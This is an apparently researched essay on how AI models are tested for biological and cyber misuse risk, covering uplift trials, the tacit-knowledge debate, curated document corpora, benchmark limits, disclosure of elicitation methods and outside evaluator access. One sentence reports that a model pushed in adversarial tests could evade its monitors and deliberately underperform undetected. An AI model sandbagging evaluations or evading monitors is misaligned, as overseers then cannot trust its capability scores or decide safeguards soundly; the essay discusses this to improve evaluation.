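In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and other researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND found a cause of the trial's low success rates other than a lack of practical skill, which had seemed to be the obstacle. They read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and focused on a step in one core task where participants had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method for combining them. This step required no practical work.

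The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly because the materials they asked for included the right ones. Many also asked for wrong ones and used them. By their final attempts, only 29 had both the right materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12/29), compared with 21% (12/56) using the original count.

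Much of the trouble came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models often gave incorrect guidance and struggled with poorly written questions, but that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

Sixty people in the model group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This rough estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, better information at this one step could plausibly have raised the success rate on that task substantially.

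This somewhat strengthens the case for testing with domain material. A good reference document or checking tool might prevent mistakes such as choosing the wrong item from a list. But newer models apparently avoid several of these mistakes without added material, so a corpus that would have helped in 2025 may add little now. Better advice also may not lead to better results in the lab. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, which would test this directly.

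### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If it is the main obstacle to misuse, models and documents can score much higher on tests without making an attack much more likely.

Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that people rely too heavily on the reassurance that tacit knowledge is a barrier to misuse. The term covers everything from handling basic equipment to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think misuse depends more on the basic skills, which are well documented and which many students already learn. Brent and McKelvey go further in *Contemporary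 Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), arguing that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier. It may matter more than their argument suggests, because a beginner working alone has to recognise when something has gone wrong, while students who learn a technique in a few days usually have a teacher beside them. Hong and colleagues suspect that a lack of expert judgement is why models that do so well on benchmarks helped their novices so little. An expert can spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question, but a novice may not know that the answer is incomplete.

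The trial's results partly support both sides. About 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that the work is not easy to learn alone. But 55% of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because it required tacit knowledge. The reanalysis also shows that some of the failures on other tasks had little to do with manual skill.

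Jia and colleagues take from earlier research a distinction between "weak" and "somatic" tacit knowledge, which is useful for judging domain material. Weak tacit knowledge is what experts could write down but mostly haven't, or have written where few people will find it. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, such as muscle memory. An experienced repairer could put weak tacit knowledge into a playbook, for example by explaining which of two similar faults to suspect first, but no playbook can give the reader a steady hand. The dispute therefore depends on how much of what holds attackers back could go into a document, and nobody has measured that.

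### Separating the documents from the model

To find out what domain material contributes to danger, researchers need to compare four groups of people, who have either the internet alone or the internet plus the corpus, a model, or both. The earlier example of the repairers can show why, if we add one more invented figure for those who have a model but no manual.

| What the repairers have besides the internet | Faults they fix |
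|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| The manual | 60% |
| A model | 45% |
| The manual and a model | 70% |

The model adds 15 points for repairers without the manual, but only ten for those who have it. The difference between the two gains is the interaction:

(both − corpus alone) − (model alone − internet alone) = (70 − 60) − (45 − 30) = −5

Here it is negative, because the manual and the model provide some of the same help. It would be positive for documents that people can't use without a model, such as scanned pages in a language they can't read. In either case, the documents could raise the model's own score from 40% to 80%, so testers can't tell from that increase which case applies.

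As of December 2026, no public trial appears to have compared all four groups. Active Site and AISI compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third group, the model working alone, to show whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answers. They also recommend varying retrieval, tools and other scaffolding where possible, but they don't ask for a group with the corpus and no model.

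Zhang and colleagues came closest, more or less by accident. For one long virology task, they gave participants in both groups the key published paper. People without a model scored 0.582 and people with one scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was the only one of the eight sets on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had less to add because participants could read the paper instead of searching for information.

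If that is right, the paper gave participants help that they would otherwise have got from a model. But every group had the paper, so the explanation is a guess. The researchers also did not give the paper to the models, accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and had some trouble with models refusing to answer. This is one result from a small study, so it can't support a general claim that good documents make models redundant.

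### What a higher benchmark score can establish

Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what the testers measured and which claims the results support. Somebody who can pick the capital of Laos from four cities may not be able to name it unprompted. Likewise, a model that finds errors planted in a published protocol hasn't directly shown that it can help a person work out why an experiment failed. The two abilities may overlap, but showing the second requires its own evidence.

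A higher score with a curated corpus shows that the model can use those documents to answer those questions. It is also evidence about effective capability if the questions resemble real work. The score alone does not show whether a person would get the same help or could act on it. Turner's (2026) review of the wider field, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also treats the connection between scores and real-world risk as needing more work.

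Low scores can be more informative. If a model can't answer the questions even with excellent documents, a novice using it with worse ones is unlikely to get the answers. A low score is therefore more reassuring when the test includes domain material, and a high score with that material can show that a low score on a plain test was less reassuring than it seemed.

However, strong models now produce few low scores. Epoch AI found that the public benchmarks AI companies use for biological risk had all rapidly saturated, though the implications for the risk itself are uncertain. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) also found that many tasks no longer provide information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, but this relevance is still theoretical.

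Researchers can't ethically have people attempt the dangerous task, so they use a safe substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether results on the substitute predict results on similar tasks. As an example of a passing standard, they suggest that the substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results. A substitute that barely passed would leave almost three quarters unexplained, so even a validated test could be a rough guide to danger.

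Companies should not ignore a high score until a trial confirms it. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) relays the argument that in biology a missed danger does vastly more harm than a false alarm, so waiting for the best evidence is also risky. That is a good reason to take precautions early, but a weaker reason to treat every extra point on a benchmark as extra danger, because a company could then raise or lower its apparent risk by changing the retrieval corpus.

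### The evidence still missing

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk fell into a much narrower range after respondents saw the Active Site trial results and one another's estimates. The forecasters also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a judgement, but it suggests that even a large effect in the laboratory would increase the danger by a smaller factor.

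Trials are too slow to run for every model. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It also covered only novices. Expert teams are more likely to have a curated corpus, but they are harder to recruit and test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study, argues that such studies should describe how AI changes what people do instead of aiming for a single yes or no. Such descriptions could show whether people fail for lack of information or skill, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how large the effect is.

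Testers will therefore go on relying on model scores between trials, and they need to know which scores to use. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past studies to work out how well benchmark results predict human uplift. The same approach could compare scores from models with and without domain material. Testers would have a strong reason to include the material if it made scores clearly better at predicting what people later achieved in practice. If plain scores predicted this just as well, the higher scores obtained with domain material would add nothing to the assessment of risk. The answer could differ between novices and experts. It could also differ between biology and cybersecurity, because in cybersecurity a model can do much of the work itself and manual skill is rarely the obstacle.

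## What evaluation protocols now ask for and what has been proposed

Nobody has yet worked out which scores best predict what people can do in practice, so readers have to judge a score partly by how testers obtained it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about their methods with the elicitation requirements in Appendix 3.2 of the European code. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published some methods, and that Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published none.

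The table shows the kinds of test for which the three companies reported each method. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Method | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation or repeated attempts | CBRN, cyber, alignment | Cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, AI research, deception |
| Scaffolding | Cyber | Used, tests not specified | Cyber, AI research, deception |
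| Tools | CBRN, cyber | Cyber | Cyber |
| Prompt engineering | CBRN | Used, tests not specified | CBRN, cyber |
| Versions trained not to refuse | CBRN | Used, tests not specified | Not listed |

No entry mentions retrieval, playbooks or curated documents. Anthropic reported using tools and agent harnesses in its CBRN tests, but the institute didn't record whether they were generic or made for biology.

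A gap in such a table can mean that a company didn't use a method, or that it used the method but didn't report it. OpenAI's column is also unclear, because the company said it applied several methods "where relevant" without specifying in which evaluations. Developers rarely state what they left out. Wallace and colleagues did so for gpt-oss, acknowledging that they hadn't used some specialist software. Readers can allow for a stated omission much more easily than for one the report doesn't mention.

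### What has changed since 2025

The main cybersecurity finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a Critical rating for Astra when the model has help. OpenAI based the rating on public and private automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments.

OpenAI has added biology tests that differ a good deal in how much help the model gets. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several of them. In one, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, work that would take weeks in a real laboratory. The simulation assumed an advanced facility with several resources the model could use. OpenAI has not yet set a score that would suggest a worrying amount of uplift, so it isn't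 clear what a high score would change.

In another test, two experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive ideas about biological threats from a version of the model without guardrails. They kept their prompts minimal and open-ended, to imitate how an adversary without specialised knowledge would start, and concluded that the model was weak at coming up with new threats. This is reassuring about that kind of adversary, but much less so about a specialist team that would ask more precise questions and supply its own documents. OpenAI therefore seems to match at least some of its tests to particular users, but the two tests cover such different tasks that their results don't show how much the extra help mattered.

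Anthropic's elicitation is harder to judge from outside. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that they have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and it cites outside testing by METR. An independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* card agrees with the company that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to cross the relevant threshold for chemical and biological risks. But the reviewers thought this conclusion relied too heavily on subjective, time-consuming evaluations by a few experts. They also suspected poor elicitation in one of the automated tests, but Anthropic hadn't disclosed enough for them to be certain.

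Google reports its results under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April 2026. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and took an exploratory approach to misalignment. The later Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on elicitation, but the heading alone doesn't show what material the testers used.

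Z.ai, one of the five developers with no methods listed in 2025, has since worked on the framework in which Tse and colleagues recommend worst-case testing of open-weight models. The recommendation publicly commits the company to a demanding standard, though it is not a test result.

The published evidence does not show whether any of the three largest developers has tested a model with a curated corpus for a dangerous field. A company might have done so without disclosing it, for security reasons. NIST suggests limiting who sees detailed threat scenarios and routes to harm, but it lists the tools that testers gave a model among the things they can disclose. A company could presumably disclose that it had used a document collection, and how much the score rose, without describing the contents.

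### Guidance on tools, scaffolds and documents

The same NIST draft on misuse contains the most direct official reference to domain material. In the main text, NIST recommends maximising a model's performance by adjusting prompts, scaffolding and training, or by "other means". An appendix on chemical and biological risks adds to this list retrieval systems that give a model domain-specific knowledge and reference materials. NIST also suggests testing models with tools that human experts normally use, such as literature search and bioinformatics software. It cites pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes, in which models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics packages.

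Those studies concern tools, so they don't show what a reference collection would add. NIST writes that organisations "can consider" retrieval, and the document is a January 2025 draft of voluntary guidance, so a developer that tested without documents would not be violating it.

Another part of NIST's advice is poorly suited to tests involving domain material. To save effort, NIST suggests starting with quick automated tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. This works well when a model fails a quick test because it lacks skill. But if the model fails because it lacks a few facts, a developer following this advice may stop before anyone has tried supplying them. The models most likely to gain from a corpus might then never get a fuller test.

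NIST has a separate draft on benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and agents, and was open for comment until the end of March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science drew on it for its own guidance in July. Both documents emphasise comparability, external validity and cost control.

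These three principles conflict here. Comparability favours giving every model the same material, or none. External validity, the principle that test conditions should resemble real use, favours including whatever users are likely to have. Cost control counts against anything that takes specialists months to prepare. The network resolves the conflict between comparability and external validity according to the purpose of the test. It does not cover agent tests, however, and refers readers to NIST's draft and METR's protocol for advice on matters such as scaffold design.

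In separate advice on preventing agents from cheating, NIST suggests standardising what agents may use on each benchmark. A standard set-up can still include extra resources. The designers of a repair benchmark, for instance, could let every agent open the service manual but not search for published solutions. They would still have to decide whether a manual that makes the task easy is legitimate help or reveals too much of the answer.

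### Why results are hard to compare

Readers learn little from even a well-designed test if they can't find out what the model had access to. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in the documents that companies publish with their models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, but none had a well-developed list of elicitation conditions, which is where a reader would look for the search, tools and documents the model was given.

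The problem persisted into 2026. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October, finds that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. One company's results can also be hard to compare over time. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns against directly comparing the card's safety scores with those in most earlier cards, because the company keeps changing its policies, datasets and graders.

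One of GovAI's nine recommendations is that developers report biological uplift in a standardised format. Regulators could then see whether one company had compared its model with the internet and another with an older model. A common format would reveal differences between evaluations but not remove them, because two companies could fill in the same form after giving their models quite different documents.

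GovAI also points out that evaluations have mostly tested the standard public version of a model. It recommends assessing trusted-access programmes separately, because they can materially change the risk. In these programmes, a company gives vetted users, such as research laboratories, access that it withholds from the public. Laboratories are much more likely than ordinary customers to have their own document collections and specialist software, so a test of the public version could miss these resources as well as the programme's looser safeguards. This supports testing models with the access and resources their users have, although vetting should make misuse less likely.

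The law that the report addresses gives developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. Some of the report's recommendations would need new guidance from the European Union's AI Office or a revised code, so developers may not face a firm requirement soon.

### Testing with and without the material

The published proposal closest to a paired test comes from the think tank IAPS. Its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommends considering both a model's "absolute" capabilities and its capabilities with components such as scaffolding and tools. IAPS doesn't list documents among these components, but the reasoning extends to them easily. SkillsBench already reports results with and without playbooks.

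Like AISI's results at several compute budgets, paired results are useful to both sides of the main dispute. Both sides would have both scores, even if they disagree about which one to act on.

Testing with these additions requires a second set of runs, and usually somebody has to make the material first. The number of runs grows quickly if testers want to know which addition made the difference. Search, documents, a playbook and specialist tools can each be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 set-ups. Testing the additions one at a time takes fewer runs but may miss their combined effects. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that are not readily apparent when testers evaluate either in isolation. It describes these concerns as preliminary and does not report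 a measured effect.

Tuning the evaluation method also leaves fewer questions for the final test. The International Network advises evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for initial exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Without this separation, evaluators may tune their methods to the particular questions and overestimate the model's capabilities. The same risk presumably applies when the curators of a retrieval corpus have seen the questions.

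But dangerous fields have few good questions, and holding most of them back for tuning leaves a small final test. Suppose that testers run *n* questions both with and without a corpus. Let *b* be the number that the model gets right only with the corpus, and *c* the number it gets right only without it. Then

lift = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

With 200 questions, a tester might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. If *b* is 8 and *c* is 3, the lift is about 11 points, but the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the corpus may have made no difference. If the tester had kept all 200 questions for the final test and found changes in the same proportions, the margin would be about 7 points, and the lift would be fairly clear. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number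 of questions usually matters more. For a small benchmark, testers may have to tune on questions from another source.

The main objection to paired testing is that it doesn't settle which score to compare with the danger threshold. A company could publish both and act on the lower one. NIST partly answers this in its advice on chemical and biological tests, where it suggests trying several configurations, documenting how the results differ, and erring on the side of caution when they conflict. Such caution is sensible when testers don't know which set-up is more realistic, but it would overstate the risk from a novice who could never obtain the documents.

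### Stating the effort and budget

Having testers report what they tried takes far fewer resources. The international network asks evaluators to record every change to a test, including settings they discarded, with the reason for each change and its effect. It also asks them to report how much reasoning they allowed the model. NIST suggests disclosing the number of runs, the tools available and any limits on their use.

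This information is especially important for a plain test with a safety margin, because METR's experiments showed that the right margin depends on how much work has already gone into the model. People outside the field could also use it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) observes that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer who sees only a score cannot tell whether it reflects a week of work or an afternoon.

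Good records also help with ordinary mistakes. Less than three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the test. The error did not involve dangerous capabilities, but a similar one in a biology test could have affected a decision about safeguards.

Careful logging takes staff time, and the network doesn't say what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. A more serious weakness is that a long record doesn't prove that the testers looked in the right place or that the model did its best. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in adversarial tests, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Evaluators could therefore put in considerable effort, record it honestly, and still report a score that is far too low.

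### Deeper access for outside evaluators

An outside team might notice what a company's own testers missed, or bring material that they don't have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that such teams usually get too little access, information and time. They describe three levels of access:

- Evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but receive minimal information about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
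- Evaluators also get limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information, which might suit a significant jump in capabilities.
- Evaluators get full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information. This might be appropriate when a decision to release the model depends on the results.

With deeper access, evaluators should miss fewer dangerous capabilities, so the proposal mainly serves people who want fuller testing. Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access could reduce false alarms, because evaluators would have more context and could repeat their tests.

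For domain material, time may matter more than access to a model's internals. Anyone who can prompt a model can include a page from a manual, but finding suitable documents, preparing them and checking whether the model uses them properly takes much longer. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days, which gives a team time to design its own methods.

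SecureBio had one week in April 2026 to assess a pre-release model, with the developer's biological content filters switched off. The model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's fixed question sets. Its results on agent tasks, one of which involved specialised biological AI tools, were also strong but less conclusive. So outside testers already use domain tools at least sometimes, and a week is enough to get useful results from tests prepared in advance.

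SecureBio says it tests models in a form as close as possible to the one the company will release, including the tools and reasoning settings. This makes the results relevant to ordinary customers. Adler and others worry about what users could do by adding their own material later, which this approach tests less completely.

Giving evaluators more access means the company has to find staff to support them and may have to delay a release. Security is the more difficult objection. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or examine its safeguards learn things that would help an attacker, and those who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with restricted interfaces, temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and other measures common in other industries. Their argument concerns the company's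 secrets. If evaluators bring a curated corpus for a dangerous field, they also have something to protect, and the security problems RUSI found become more worrying.

### Retesting when tools change

NIST suggests accounting for tools that users discover after the tests, and perhaps forecasting how much a model's performance will improve with better tools and scaffolds. A forecast takes fewer resources than a new test and serves as a safety margin based on expected progress. It is likely to be least reliable when one new collection of documents suddenly supplies what a model lacked.

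Alternatively, developers could test again. GovAI recommends that they set up processes to monitor biological risks after release and escalate new findings, which could give them a reason to retest. Open Philanthropy had already asked researchers to find out which improvements should trigger a new evaluation, but that is hard to answer in general. There are too many public playbooks for a developer to respond to each new one, and if it waits for evidence that people are misusing its model, it may wait too long.

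Retesting also requires the original model. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators keep stable access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat their work. The same access would let evaluators test an old model with new documents and measure the change. Without it, they could not tell whether a higher score came from the documents or from an update to the model.

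A new result matters only if the developer can act on it. GovAI recommends tying each capability threshold to a specific response, so that a company knows in advance what it will do if a retest shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Once the weights are public, the developer can only warn people and change its plans for the next model.
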